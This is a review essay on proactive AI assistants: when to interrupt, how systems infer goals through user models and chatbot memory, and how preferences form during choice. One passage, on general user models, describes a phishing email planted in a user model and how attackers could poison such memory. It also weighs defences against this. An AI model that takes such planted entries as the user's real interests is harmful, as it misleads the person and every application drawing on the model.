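For example, suppose there is a 70% chance that the person is concentrating on their writing, when an alert costs them the equivalent of 10 cents, and a 30% chance that they are browsing, when it costs 1 cent. The expected cost is 7.3 cents. Suppose also that the message has a 20% chance of being urgent, in which case it loses 1 cent of value a minute, and otherwise loses 0.05 cents a minute. On average it loses 0.24 cents a minute. If the person will check their email in 20 minutes anyway, an alert is worth 4.8 cents, so the system should not send one. If they won't check for an hour, an alert is worth 14.4 cents, so the system should send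 one. The system may therefore be right to alert one person to a message but not another who is just as busy and checks their email more often.

Bundling messages can also help. Two such messages are worth 9.6 cents together, so one alert about both would be worthwhile if it cost 8 cents, even though neither message justified an alert alone. The paper warns that adding the values can overstate the benefit, since messages that arrive together often concern the same thing.

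*Models of Attention in Computing and Communication* (Horvitz, Kadie and colleagues, 2003) describes a larger system, the Notification Platform, which did this calculation for several devices at once. It estimated which of about 15 states of attention the person was in, then put a dollar value on delivering each message by each available means, from a silent thumbnail to a loud chime. Users could adjust the interruption costs with sliders. These costs can also be set by asking people what they would pay to avoid an alert in a given situation.

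An alert can be held until the person is free or a time limit runs out, whichever comes first. Achloptas and Horvitz study this policy in *Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption*. They analysed three working days of data from 113 employees, who had set their own rules for when they counted as busy, based on which program was active and whether there was conversation in the office. The 4,803 busy spells lasted 43 seconds on average, and the great majority ended within a minute or two. A message that arrives at a random moment during busy time is more likely to land in a long spell, so its average wait, calculated from the published mean and spread, would be about 53 seconds. That is still a short delay for most email. But these rules may miss many busy moments, since a person can switch to a "free" program while still thinking hard about the last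 one.

To set the time limit, let c be the cost of interrupting a busy person, λ the chance per second that they become free, and f′(t) the rate at which the message is losing value after t seconds. Waiting another second loses f′(t) but has a chance λ of avoiding the cost c. Waiting is therefore worthwhile as long as

f′(t) < λc

If busy spells last 43 seconds on average, λ, the rate at which a busy person becomes free, is about 1/43 per second. When an interruption costs 43 cents, λc is about one cent a second, and the system should keep waiting while the message loses value more slowly than that. A meeting reminder loses value slowly at first, quickly as the meeting approaches, and hardly at all once it is too late to attend. For such messages, Achloptas and Horvitz show that the system should either interrupt when the loss rate first reaches λc or wait until the person is free, however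 long that takes, whichever has the lower expected cost. The calculation assumes that the chance of becoming free doesn't depend on how long the person has already been busy.

### Finding a gap

A system can also look for breakpoints, the boundaries between one task or subtask and the next. *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (Zhang, Davis and colleagues, 2026) cites research from 1986 to 2005 suggesting that people find interruptions less disruptive at these points. Someone who has just sent an email has less to keep in mind than someone halfway through writing one. Some breakpoints, such as the end of a sentence or the closing of a document, are also easy to detect without estimating the person's state of mind.

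Other researchers tried to predict directly how open a person was to interruption. In *Predicting Human Interruptibility with Sensors*, Fogarty, Hudson and colleagues observe that people can usually tell at a glance whether someone is busy, while computers and phones have little information about the social situation around them. The team recorded 600 hours of four office workers at work and prompted them at random times to report how interruptible they were. The researchers worked out from the recordings what various sensors would have detected, without building the sensors, and trained statistical models on the results. The best model distinguished "highly non-interruptible" moments from the rest with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 76.9% for people who watched the recordings and 68.0% for always giving the more common answer. The human observers' accuracy was a low standard to beat, however,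 and four office workers are a narrow sample.

### Why timing is hard to evaluate

An (2026), in *When Should the Agent Speak?*, surveys intervention timing for assistants that are always on, such as those in smart glasses. An argues that interruptibility researchers from 1999 to 2017 rigorously quantified the downsides of interrupting, but that their assistants could do little once they found a good moment. LookOut could fill in an appointment, and the Notification Platform could deliver somebody else's message. The agents of 2024 to 2026 can do far more, but researchers have rediscovered the downsides only piecemeal. Some studies penalise false alarms, while others consider mental load, breaches of social norms or the amount of computation used. An finds no work that combines them.

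In An's view, the main obstacle is evaluation. Health apps can already learn when to step in. A walking app, for instance, can send or withhold prompts at random and count the steps people take soon afterwards to learn which moments work. An assistant that mentions a calendar clash has no similar count to show whether the interruption helped. Without an agreed measure of success, reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good outcomes, lacks a sound reward. Evangelopoulos (2026) argues in *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* that coding agents face a similar problem, because the field lacks metrics that separate useful unrequested work from mere activity.

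An proposes a benchmark that explicitly penalizes interruptions. In an automated test on 131.5 hours of labels, its scores distinguished between the reference policies. This is a useful check, but it doesn't show that people would prefer to live with the policy that scores best.

### Performance, engagement and control

Success can be measured in several plausible ways, and the results can conflict. The Technical University of Munich's *Should AI Ask First?* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Otmani and colleagues at the university had 81 people watch a 14-minute video about Bayes' theorem with an AI mentor. For some, the mentor waited for questions. For the others, it offered short prompts at natural boundaries, such as the start of a chapter, but held off for a while if the learner had just talked to it.

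Learners with the proactive mentor exchanged an average of 10.51 messages with it, compared with 2.89 for learners whose mentor waited. Only 3 of the 37 learners in the proactive group (8.1%) never interacted with the mentor, compared with 14 of 44 (31.8%) in the other group. Some of this increase is due to the design, because a mentor that starts conversations gives people something to reply to. But the proactive group's conversations were also deeper and less often off topic. Both groups did better on a test after the video than before it, and their gains did not differ significantly. The learners whose mentor waited reported more choice and control.

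The best policy therefore depends on what is measured. People exchange more messages with the proactive mentor but feel more in control with the one that waits. Test scores don't clearly differ between the two, at least after one short session. A system trained to maximise engagement could therefore learn to interrupt often without teaching people more.

Letting people choose when the AI steps in may reduce their loss of control. Luo, Caetano and colleagues (2026), in *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI*, tested this with Rush Hour, a puzzle in which players slide cars around a crowded grid to let a red car out. They divided 66 people into three groups of 22. One group had no help, one could press a button for help, and one set a timer before each puzzle, for example to get five moves after ten idle seconds. The computer helped by taking over the board and making moves that followed a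 shortest solution. Each puzzle started with a budget of $3, which fell by one cent every second and five cents for every move the computer made. Players received their average remaining budget as a bonus.

Both kinds of help made the moves more efficient, but neither got players significantly further through the puzzles than no help did. The timer group finished with less money than the group without help. The button and timer groups did about equally well and used similar amounts of help, although the timer group sat idle for longer before the help arrived (7.3 seconds, compared with 4.7). Players in both groups said they valued being able to regulate the help, and Luo and colleagues found no sign that the timer group felt a loss of agency.

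The paper also reports, on weak evidence, that people liked the timer better. On a seven-point scale, the timer group rated the AI's helpfulness at 5.0 and the button group at 4.1, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.097). It became significant only after adjusting for how much help people had used (p = 0.028) or how far they had got (p = 0.039). Having the button or the timer could affect both of these, so adjusting for them can distort the comparison. The groups were also only large enough to detect big effects reliably, so although they appeared to perform about equally well, there could be a moderate difference between them.

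The timer didn't try to infer whether a player was stuck. Luo and colleagues cite *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, but their design leaves the user to judge the right moment. When people want help may depend on how they work. In the group without help, ten of the twelve people who planned their moves systematically said they would prefer help on demand, while five of the nine who used trial and error wanted it after failed attempts.

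Zhang and colleagues gave users more detailed control in a writing program with AI partners. For example, a user could create an evidence partner and tell it to step in when a claim lacked support. The program checked for these situations whenever the writer paused for five seconds, finished a sentence or selected some text. If a partner had a suggestion, a small tag appeared beside the draft and faded after 15 seconds unless the writer clicked it.

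Sixteen employees of a large software company used the program for a week, in 66 writing sessions. They ignored 58% of its 1,100 interventions but rated its timing 7.85 out of 10 on average. These figures are compatible if an ignored tag disturbs the writer very little. By Horvitz's formula, offers that people accept 42% of the time are worthwhile if a welcome offer helps at least 1.4 times as much as an unwelcome one hurts. This counts every opened tag as welcome, which is generous. Several writers said the tags were easy to ignore because they were small, stayed out of the main text and went away by themselves.

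| What prompted the intervention | Number | Ignored | Led the writer to have the AI write or edit text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 660 | 64% | 12% |
| End of a sentence | 295 | 56% | 29% |
| Selected text | 145 | 35% | 54% |

Interruptions during pauses did worst, although earlier research treats pauses as natural breaks. A writer may pause because they are stuck or because they are concentrating, and their keyboard activity looks the same in both cases. Selecting text is closer to a request for help. Writers judged timing mostly by whether the help fitted what they were trying to do, and one recalled being annoyed when a partner stayed silent at a good moment. The 1,100 interventions don't include such missed chances.

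The trial had no comparison group and didn't test whether the writing improved. All the participants already used AI for writing, so they may have been more tolerant than most people. The trial is decent evidence that people can tolerate unobtrusive offers even when they don't want most of them, but it doesn't show whether such offers are better than a button for requesting help.

### Counting unwanted interruptions

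Some recent benchmarks penalise systems for stepping in when they shouldn't. *PRISM*, a method for deciding when an agent should offer help, uses a decision rule of the kind Horvitz proposed and reasons at greater length only in selected cases. On the ProactiveBench benchmark, it reduced false alarms by 22.78% and raised the F1 score by 20.14% compared with strong alternatives. F1 rewards a system for catching the moments when help is wanted without making too many unwanted offers. But a false-alarm rate measures only part of the harm, because it counts every unwanted offer equally, whether the person was browsing or in the middle of a difficult sentence.

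People in a group conversation may disagree about the right moment to interrupt. *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026) compares a model's timing with the turns participants considered ideal, and with the window between the earliest and latest turns they found acceptable. Models tended to speak too early.

How a system interrupts may matter as much as when. *Jarvis* (2026) describes a voice agent for meetings that can either speak up directly or raise a hand and wait for permission. Participants' average rating for "not intrusive" was 3.57 when it spoke directly and 4.70 when it raised a hand, though they rated the appropriateness of its timing similarly. The hand-raising sessions always came second, so people may have just been getting used to the agent. Still, the result fits the writing trial, where poor timing did little harm because the system interrupted with only a small tag.

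The effects of bad timing are easier to see in physical tasks. *Great! The Next Step Is* (Andrist, Bohus, Horvitz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models could tell from recordings when a person had finished one step of a task, such as binding a notebook, and was ready for the next instruction. A late instruction wastes the person's time, while an early one may confuse them and lead to a mistake. The evaluation therefore measured how much of the possible time saving each model achieved, with a strict penalty for intervening too early.

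A model can score well on ordinary accuracy and still often interrupt too early. One of the methods queries the model every second. If the model is right 99% of the time, its errors are independent and the system gives the next instruction at the first "finished", it would interrupt a two-minute step too early about 70% of the time. Andrist and colleagues found that results varied widely between models and prompting methods, with no clear winner, and concluded that the models need to improve a lot before user trials would be informative. Even the people labelling the recordings couldn't always see when a step was complete. When someone was crushing mint for a cocktail, the camera didn't show whether it was crushed enough, so the annotators trusted that person's judgment and waited for them to stop.

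## How does a system infer what a person is trying to do?

Whether and when to help someone depends on how likely they are to have a particular goal. LookOut used a text classifier to estimate the likelihood of just one goal, that a person reading a message would want to go to their calendar. In most situations, people could have many different goals. *User Modeling via Stereotypes* (Rich, 1979) gives the example of someone who asks a librarian for books on China. They could be a child who has just seen a television show, a student with a term paper to write, a tourist or a scholar of Eastern thought, and each needs different books. The librarian can see roughly how old the person is, assumes they don't read Chinese unless something suggests otherwise, and asks a few questions.

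Software has less evidence of a person's goals than another person would. Since 1979, researchers have built user models from stereotypes, then from probabilistic networks, and most recently from sentences written by language models.

### Stereotypes in Grundy

Rich's program, Grundy, recommended novels, as a librarian would. By the end of its trial it held 90 stereotypes, or clusters of traits that tend to go together. Each stereotype predicted some of a person's traits, mostly on a scale from −5 to 5, and gave each prediction a confidence rating from 0 to 1,000. For example, the word "athletic" triggered a "sports person" stereotype, which predicted a love of thrills (5, with confidence 700) and a dislike of romance (−5, with confidence 500). Grundy could therefore build a fairly full user model from a few words.

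Rich reproduces Grundy's conversation with a new user called John Greene. The name "John" activated Grundy's stereotype of men, which predicted a taste for suspense and fast plots. Grundy then asked John to describe himself, and from the word "Jewish" in his answer it inferred liberal politics and an interest in religious questions. It suggested a novel about a woman who almost becomes a nun, and John said no. Grundy had stored the reasons behind its inferences, so it could ask about them in turn, including the depth of the characters, the romance and the politics. The fourth question revealed that John had no interest in the relationship of man to God. Grundy corrected that one inference, kept the rest of the model and suggested a Thomas Pynchon novel, which John liked the sound of.

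When stereotypes predicted different values for a numerical trait, Grundy averaged the values, weighted by confidence. In one of Rich's examples, the stereotype of women puts the taste for romance at 3, with a confidence rating of 696. The stereotype of athletic people puts it at −5, with a rating of 500. For a woman who calls herself athletic, the average is (3 × 696 − 5 × 500) / (696 + 500), or about −0.3, if both ratings count in full. Grundy would treat her as indifferent to romance, which neither stereotype predicts, and would lower its confidence because of the conflict.

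Rich tested Grundy on 23 people. They said they might like 102 of the 141 books it chose for them (72%), compared with 54 of 114 books picked at random (47%). The user model helped, but some of the gain may come from how Grundy described the books. It described its own choices by the features it expected the person to like, and the random books by features picked at random.

An inference can be wrong even when several stereotypes support it. Grundy inferred that ten of the users were interested in the conflict between art and science, and nine of them were. The tenth matched three stereotypes that predicted this interest (scientist, artist and contemplative person) but didn't have it.

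### Menu searches and pauses in Lumière

Grundy relied on people describing themselves. Microsoft Research's Lumière project, which began in 1993, tried to infer what people needed from how they used a program. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) describes how the team first had human experts attempt the task. From another room, the experts watched people work on spreadsheets and typed advice, which the users thought came from an experimental help system. The experts could work out what people were trying to do, but they were typically unsure. Their mistakes also tended to reinforce themselves, because users took bad advice seriously and started trying the features it mentioned, and the experts then thought they had guessed right and gave more of the same advice.

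These sessions produced a list of clues that someone needs help, such as searching through several menus, pausing after a burst of activity, or undoing what they just did. Lumière combined the clues in a Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows from causes to their effects and probabilities for how often each cause produces each effect. In one part of the network, needing help makes menu searches and pauses more likely, and being distracted also makes pauses more likely.

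The paper doesn't print the probabilities, but made-up ones can show how the inference works. Suppose people need help 10% of the time. They search through several menus in 60% of the moments when they need help, and in 10% of the moments when they don't. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that someone who is searching the menus needs help is

P(help | search) = (0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.06 / 0.15 = 0.40

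The search has raised the probability that the person needs help from 10% to 40%. The person then pauses. If pauses are twice as common when people need help, and searches and pauses are otherwise unrelated, the probability rises to 57%. But if the phone has just rung, the call accounts for the pause, and the probability falls back towards 40%. A system that monitors only the keyboard and mouse can't detect the call, so it would still count the pause as evidence that the person is stuck.

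Clues also go out of date. A menu search from ten minutes ago is weak evidence of what the user wants now, so experts gave some clues a half-life, measured in user actions. The prototype for Excel, Microsoft's spreadsheet program, covered about 40 kinds of problem. It offered help in a small window once the probability that the user wanted it passed a threshold, which the user could change with a slider.

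### What the Office Assistant kept and dropped

In January 1997, Microsoft released the Office Assistant, the animated paper clip, as part of Office 97. Horvitz and colleagues list what changed between the Lumière prototype and the product, which still used Bayesian inference. The researchers' accounts support only part of the popular story that Microsoft replaced Lumière's Bayesian method with a cruder one to make the paper clip appear more often, and that this made it unbearable.

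| | Lumière prototype for Excel | Office Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Goals covered | About 40 problems | Up to thousands per program, in less depth |
| Evidence from actions | Combinations of actions over time | A few simple, recent actions, plus the current document and view |
| Skill of the user | Kept a lasting profile | Kept no profile and ignored skill |
| Typed questions | Combined the words with recent actions | Analysed the words separately from actions |
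| Bayesian inference | Offered help unprompted and answered questions | Worked only when the user asked for help |

The unprompted tips therefore came from a different system. In *Lumiere Project*, an account on a personal web page, Horvitz says that the Office team added a fairly simple rule-based system for this, and that the researchers worried it would distract people. Salon's *Tough Room for the 'Toons* (1997) reported that the Assistant's periodic tips were essentially random. These accounts confirm that a cruder method controlled the interruptions, but they don't give Microsoft's reason for choosing it.

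The Assistant's most notorious interruption came when someone opened a new document, typed "Dear" and a name, and pressed return. It then displayed a message saying that they seemed to be writing a letter and offering help. Steven Sinofsky, who led the design of Office 97, calls this "really the mistake" in _042. Clippy, The F*cking Clown_, from Hardcore Software.

Yet the guess about the person's goal was probably right most of the time, since people who type "Dear Bob" are usually writing a letter. The rule ignored whether they wanted help with it, which Lumière had estimated separately. The Assistant also had no record of the user's skill, so it couldn't distinguish a beginner from someone who had written hundreds of letters. People who accepted the offer got a complicated series of forms, with many options that most of them never used. Under Horvitz's decision rule, the goal was highly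 probable, but acting on it had little value.

People disagree about whether using more of Lumière would have saved the Assistant. *Hardcore Software* gives the Office team's view that the artificial intelligence proved inadequate because Office had too many commands and too many decisions to make at any moment. Neither side cites a trial of the full method in Office that could settle this. Poor inference also wasn't the only problem. Swartz found in *Why People Hate the Paperclip* that people's responses also depended on how an assistant was labelled, what it looked like and whether it was polite.

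### Inferences written as sentences

The designers of Grundy and Lumière had to decide in advance which traits or problems their programs could consider, but a language model can write almost any inference as a sentence. Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues (2025) used this ability in *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* to build a "general user model" (GUM), which draws on whatever a person does on their computer. Their worked example concerns the first author's fondness for ice cream.

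The system first takes screenshots as the person types and clicks, and one model turns these into a written description. A second model explains what the description suggests about the person and then writes a proposition. In one example, the proposition is "User periodically views ice cream recipes while writing." The model gives it a confidence of 6 out of 10 and a score for how quickly it will go out of date. When the person later sends ice cream recipes to a colleague during a meeting, the system adds a second proposition, also with a confidence of 6.

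The system then retrieves earlier propositions on the same subject by searching for shared words, favouring recent and varied results. A language model labels each one as identical, similar or unrelated. Finally, the system revises what it has found, combining the two propositions into "User is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes", with a confidence of 10.

The revised sentence makes a stronger claim than either original, because someone can look at recipes without being distracted by them. It still gets the highest possible confidence. Lumière calculates its confidence in a conclusion from the probabilities in its network. In a GUM, the language model produces a number when prompted, and checking that number against the truth is the only way to tell whether it is reliable.

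### How accurate are the propositions?

Shaikh and colleagues had 18 people each feed their last 200 emails into a GUM and judge a sample of its propositions. On average, participants rated 76% as true, including every proposition with a confidence of 10. Leaving out retrieval and revision made little difference to accuracy, though participants preferred the full system's propositions.

The researchers tested the confidence ratings with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the proposition is true, 0 if false). A true proposition with a confidence of 0.8 scores 0.04 and a false one scores 0.64, so lower is better. The full system scored 0.17, compared with 0.36 for a version without retrieval. Five other people then ran the system on their own computers for five days. They judged 79% of the sampled propositions true, and the Brier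 score was 0.28.

Shaikh and colleagues call both results well calibrated, which overstates how good they are. Giving every proposition in the email test the same confidence of 76% would have scored about 0.18, so the ratings added very little to knowing the overall accuracy. In the five-day test, a confidence of 50% for everything would have scored 0.25, which is better than the system did. Most of the error came from ratings that were too low. Shaikh and colleagues prefer underconfidence because an overconfident system may act on preferences the person doesn't have. But an assistant using these ratings in Horvitz's rule would often ask, or do nothing, when it should act.

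A true proposition may also be of little use for inferring the person's current goal. One GUM correctly identified a participant's employer, and the participant asked what was so special about that.

A better test of a user model is whether it leads to useful help. Shaikh and colleagues built an assistant called Gumbo, which asks a language model to estimate the probability that a suggestion is useful, along with its benefits and drawbacks, then compares expected utilities as Horvitz proposed. Gumbo applies this rule to each suggestion separately, which let too many through, so the researchers added a limit of one a minute. In a five-day test, participants rated a quarter of the suggestions 6 or 7 out of 7. One person received a plan for moving house that took account of the budget, the roommate and the moving date. Another 21% of the suggestions were promising, but Gumbo failed to carry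 them out. All five participants were acquaintances of the researchers, or acquaintances of acquaintances, so they may have given higher ratings than strangers would.

### Assistant memory as a user model

Commercial chatbots now build something similar from conversations. When OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory in April 2024, it mostly saved notes in response to strong cues, such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". A year later, OpenAI added a background process that draws on the person's past chats. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes the 2026 version, which combines many conversations into one picture of the person and updates it over time. In OpenAI's example, someone asks for help with a trip to Singapore. Their earlier travel chats suggest that they enjoy wildlife photography and quiet dinners, so ChatGPT recommends a bird park and a night safari over the usual sights.

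This memory is a user model, though many people think of it as a notebook. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* notes that it includes what the system has inferred as well as what people told it. As of October 2026, it could also draw on files and connected Gmail accounts, depending on plan and region, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*.

OpenAI's own tests show large improvements in ChatGPT's memory. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives the scores for 2025 and 2026. The score for recalling facts rose from 67.9% to 82.8%, for following preferences from 55.3% to 71.3%, and for accuracy over time from 52.2% to 75.1%. These scores can't be compared with the GUM's 76% because OpenAI tested whether ChatGPT correctly uses what it has learned about someone, while participants in the GUM study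 judged whether the inferences themselves were true.

### Common errors

A system can easily mistake a habit for a wish. One person in the email test sometimes ordered food for delivery, and the GUM inferred that they valued convenience and were willing to pay for it. That may be true, or they may have wanted to cook but kept running out of time. Shaikh and colleagues note that an accurate model of someone's behaviour could help them do things that aren't good for them, such as cancelling meetings with their supervisor to make more ice cream. What people say they enjoy can help a system tell habits from wishes. Gumbo's model of one participant recorded that they liked planning their own trips, so it offered a few ideas for their honeymoon and left the itinerary to them.

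Another common error is to assume that what was once true of a person still is. In an example from OpenAI, someone asks for a dinner recommendation in Singapore. Long after returning to California, they ask for takeaway that's still open, and ChatGPT suggests restaurants in Singapore. ChatGPT's newer memory changes "going to Singapore in July" to "went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. Trips are a fairly easy case because they have dates. Someone who gives up running may stop mentioning it, and a system can't easily tell them from a runner who hasn't had anything to ask.

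When several people use one account, the system may treat them as one person. Suppose a parent asks ChatGPT about mortgages, and their ten-year-old uses the same account for a school project on volcanoes. ChatGPT may then record that the parent is interested in volcanoes, or explain interest rates to the parent as if to a child. Grundy avoided this by asking for a name at the start of each session and keeping a separate file for each user. An assistant that stays logged in on a family computer doesn't ask who is using it, and more data won't correct the mistake if both people keep using the account.

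Other people can also put false entries into a user model, because they write much of what appears on the user's screen. In the email test, a participant found propositions based on a phishing email. The GUM had recorded the email's contents as the participant's own interests, with fairly high confidence. The sender presumably wasn't targeting the GUM, but an attacker could write messages intended to change one. A planted entry could affect every application that uses the model, long after the person has deleted the email.

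Shaikh and colleagues suggest filtering out such messages, or asking the person to confirm anything that seems out of character. Asking for confirmation works best against clumsy attacks. If the model already records that someone travels a lot, a planted interest in a particular airline wouldn't seem out of character. Tracking who wrote each message would also help, since receiving an email about an investment is much weaker evidence of interest than replying to it. It is unknown how common planted entries are, and the evidence here comes from a single participant.

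### Why behaviour can't settle what someone wants

Some of these errors will become rarer as models improve, but different goals can lead to exactly the same behaviour. Suppose the person who received the email about the budget opens their calendar and looks at Thursday afternoon. They may be looking for a free hour, or for an excuse. Bayes' theorem, written in terms of odds, gives

P(wants to meet | looks) / P(wants to avoid it | looks) = [P(wants to meet) / P(wants to avoid it)] × [P(looks | wants to meet) / P(looks | wants to avoid it)]

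If people with either goal are equally likely to check the calendar, the last ratio is 1, and seeing someone check it doesn't change the odds. An assistant that started 70% sure that the person wants to meet should still be 70% sure after watching them check the calendar once, or twenty times. More observation helps only when the two goals lead to different actions, as when the person starts a reply with "Sorry".

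Preferences are even harder to infer, because what people do also depends on what they know. Lumière's researchers counted it as a clue when someone used a long series of commands for a task that had a shortcut. That person may not know about the shortcut and would then probably welcome a tip. Or they may know about it and prefer the long way, perhaps because they can check each step. A system can't tell which is true from the commands alone, so it has to assume what the person knows in order to infer what they prefer.

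Asking a question can help a system distinguish between people who act the same way but have different goals. Horvitz and colleagues experimented with calculating which unknown fact was most worth finding out, and noted that a system can ask people about their goals. Rich was more wary of relying on the answers, citing experiments in which people gave poor accounts of their own thinking. Asking people what they prefer also assumes that they already have a preference.

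## What if the person has not yet formed a preference?

Suppose the person tells the assistant to arrange the budget meeting for Thursday and says nothing more. They may still care about details they left out. Perhaps they hate meetings before ten and assumed the assistant knew. Perhaps they forgot that they have to leave at half past three to collect a child from school, but would say so at once if the assistant suggested four o'clock. Or perhaps they have no view on whether the colleague should send the figures in advance because they have never thought about it, in which case their preference is unformed.

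| Preference | Example | Response to "Any preferences?" | What brings it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held but unstated | No meetings before ten | Probably a useful answer | Almost any question |
| Held but forgotten | Has to leave at half past three | Probably "no" | A specific question, or a proposed time |
| Not yet formed | Whether to see the figures first | "No", or an answer made up on the spot | Something to react to, or facts about why it matters |

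An assistant often can't tell whether it has reminded someone of a preference or led them to form one. *DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) describes a writing program that generates many versions of a text, finds the main ways in which their style differs, and gives the writer a slider for each. The 16 people who tried it found the sliders useful, but 15 disagreed that they would have thought to ask for the same changes in a prompt. The program did the same thing for all of them, but for some writers a slider put a name to a vague wish they already had, while others saw a kind of change that they said they couldn't have named beforehand.

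### Preferences that people form while choosing

Standard economic theory assumes that people already have a ranking of all their options and choose the highest. Since around 1970, psychologists have gathered evidence that people often form a preference only when asked for it, and that the preference depends on how they are asked. Baruch Fischhoff raised this concern in the title of a 1991 article on eliciting values, "Is there anything in there?", and James Bettman, Mary Frances Luce and John Payne made a similar case about consumers in 1998. Simon (2008) describes a literature in which people are often unsure of their preferences and change them as they decide.

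*The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) begins with a story about three baseball umpires. One calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." If preferences likewise don't exist until a person has to state them, an assistant's question helps to produce the answer it gets.

The classic evidence comes from *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971), in which 173 students chose between pairs of imaginary bets. In one pair, the safe bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Both bets are worth about $3.95 on average. After an hour of other work, the students saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would accept for each.

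Someone who prefers the safe bet should put a higher price on it than on the long shot. But every time they had chosen the safe bet, 127 of the students (73%) later put a higher price on the long shot.

Lichtenstein and Slovic attribute this to the different ways people price bets and choose between them. To name a price, people start from the amount they could win and adjust it downward for the odds, usually not far enough. When they choose between two bets, they have no such starting point, so the size of the prize matters less.

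The students rated the strength of their preferences at 2.94 on average, on a scale from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong), so they weren't just indifferent. The ratings were as high for the choices they later contradicted as for the others. Asking these students how sure they were would therefore not have helped an assistant tell which answers depended on the question.

Carelessness alone doesn't explain this inconsistency. In a third experiment, 14 students played for real money, made each choice three times and heard a reminder of their earlier answers before the third. They still put the higher price on the long shot in 56% of the cases where they had chosen the safe bet. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's interview with one student, the safe bet offered a near-certain 400 points and the long shot a 31% chance of 1,600. He chose the safe bet all three times, but priced it at 400 each time and the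 long shot at 500, 650 and 550. When asked, he said he was satisfied with his choices and prices.

Someone with these preferences can lose points without playing either bet. If the long shot is really worth 550 points to him, he should be willing to buy it for 550, swap it for the safe bet, which he prefers, and sell the safe bet for 400. He would then have 150 fewer points and neither bet.

In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic report repeating the study on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. In a typical pair of bets, each was worth nine chips on average. According to Slovic, 87% of the people who chose the safe bet put a higher price on the long shot.

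The same thing happens outside gambling. In one study that Slovic describes, people read about two road safety programmes, one of which saved more lives but cost more for each life saved. Asked to choose, 67% picked the programme that saved more lives. Other people saw the same problem with one number missing and filled in a value that would make the two programmes equally good. Their answers implied that only 4% would have picked the programme that saved more lives. When people choose, they tend to go by the most important feature, whereas filling in a number makes them weigh one feature against another.

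An assistant booking a flight could run into the same problem. If it asks someone to choose between a direct flight and a cheaper one with a stop, they may choose the direct flight. If it asks how much extra they would pay to fly direct, they may name less than the price difference. Both answers are sincere, but they lead to different bookings.

### How far the argument goes

Economists tried hard to eliminate these reversals. David Grether and Charles Plott listed 13 ways in which the original experiments might have misled people, including that psychologists had run them, and designed their own experiments to rule these out, but the reversals remained. Two later teams eliminated them in markets where people made the same kind of decision repeatedly, saw the results and paid heavily for being inconsistent. This suggests that people can have stable preferences about things they choose often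 and get feedback on, such as their usual lunch. Slovic makes the argument only for choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments.

A reversal also doesn't prove that the person had no preference to begin with. In a 1990 study, nearly two-thirds of reversals came from people overpricing the long shot. When offered the choice between the bet and the price they had named for it, they took the cash. One could say that these people prefer the safe bet and that asking for a price is a bad way to find that out. Slovic doesn't accept that choices reveal the true preference and prices distort it. Settling this would require measuring the preference without using choices or prices, and it isn't clear how to do that. On either view, one answer to one question gives an assistant only weak evidence of what a person wants when the choice is unfamiliar.

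Some evidence suggests that preferences are fairly stable within a conversation. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoverLLM*, checked 75 conversations in which people wrote a story, poem or essay with an AI model. Only four contained a genuine reversal of a preference. But people spent about 15 minutes on the task, and nobody tested whether a different way of asking would have led them to different preferences.

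### CoPref: questions, examples and explanations

*Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) argues that most AI agents, and most of the tests for them, assume an expert user who can answer any question about what they want. Someone buying their first hiking boots can give a size and a budget. But if the assistant asks how deep the lugs should be, the buyer may never have heard of lugs, the ridges on the sole that affect where it is safe to walk.

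Their model of a less expert user is called CoPref, short for "co-constructed preferences". Let F be the set of features that could matter to the user. The preference state Sₜ is the set of features on which the user has formed a preference by turn t of the conversation. For an expert, Sₜ = F from the start. A CoPref user begins with only a few features in S₁, and after each message from the assistant

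Sₜ₊₁ = Sₜ ∪ Uₜ

where Uₜ is the set of features that the assistant has just brought up in a way that lets the user form a preference. Which way works depends on the feature, and for this Saracay and colleagues borrow a distinction from the economics of information:

- **Search features**, such as price and size, need no further information. A question is enough.
- **Experience features** are ones that people can judge when they see them but not before. The assistant has to show examples.
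- **Credence features** require knowledge that the user lacks, such as the difference between viscose and lyocell fabric. The assistant has to explain.

Examples and explanations also work for search features, but questions work only for these features. An assistant that only asks questions therefore cannot help the user form preferences about other kinds of features.

To test the model, Saracay and colleagues had 25 people imagine shopping for a sweater. A form asked everyone about the same ten features, including neckline, material and shoulder style. They could answer, say they didn't care, or say they weren't sure and ask for either examples or an explanation. Everyone asked for help at least once; 44% asked for examples on some features and explanations on others, and the rest used only one kind of help. People stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the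 time after an explanation. Gender was the only feature on which everyone needed the same kind of help or none, so an assistant can't rely on a fixed list of what needs explaining.

The sample was small and mostly young, and the researchers recruited it by word of mouth. The form offered help beside every question, so some people may have asked for examples out of curiosity when they could already have answered. The researchers then counted anything people typed afterwards as a preference. They had no comparison group that was simply asked the question again, and they didn't check whether people still held the preference a week later. Lichtenstein and Slovic's students also gave definite answers, so a definite answer alone doesn't show a lasting preference. The study is good evidence that people often want help before they answer, but weaker evidence that the help gave them a lasting preference.

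### How well do AI models help?

CoShop, a benchmark in the same paper, tests AI models with simulated CoPref users who are shopping for clothes, films or books. Each category has 100 users, each based on a real person's purchases or ratings. The target is the last item the person bought or rated highly. On average, a clothes shopper could have preferences on about 37 features of the target, but starts with only four.

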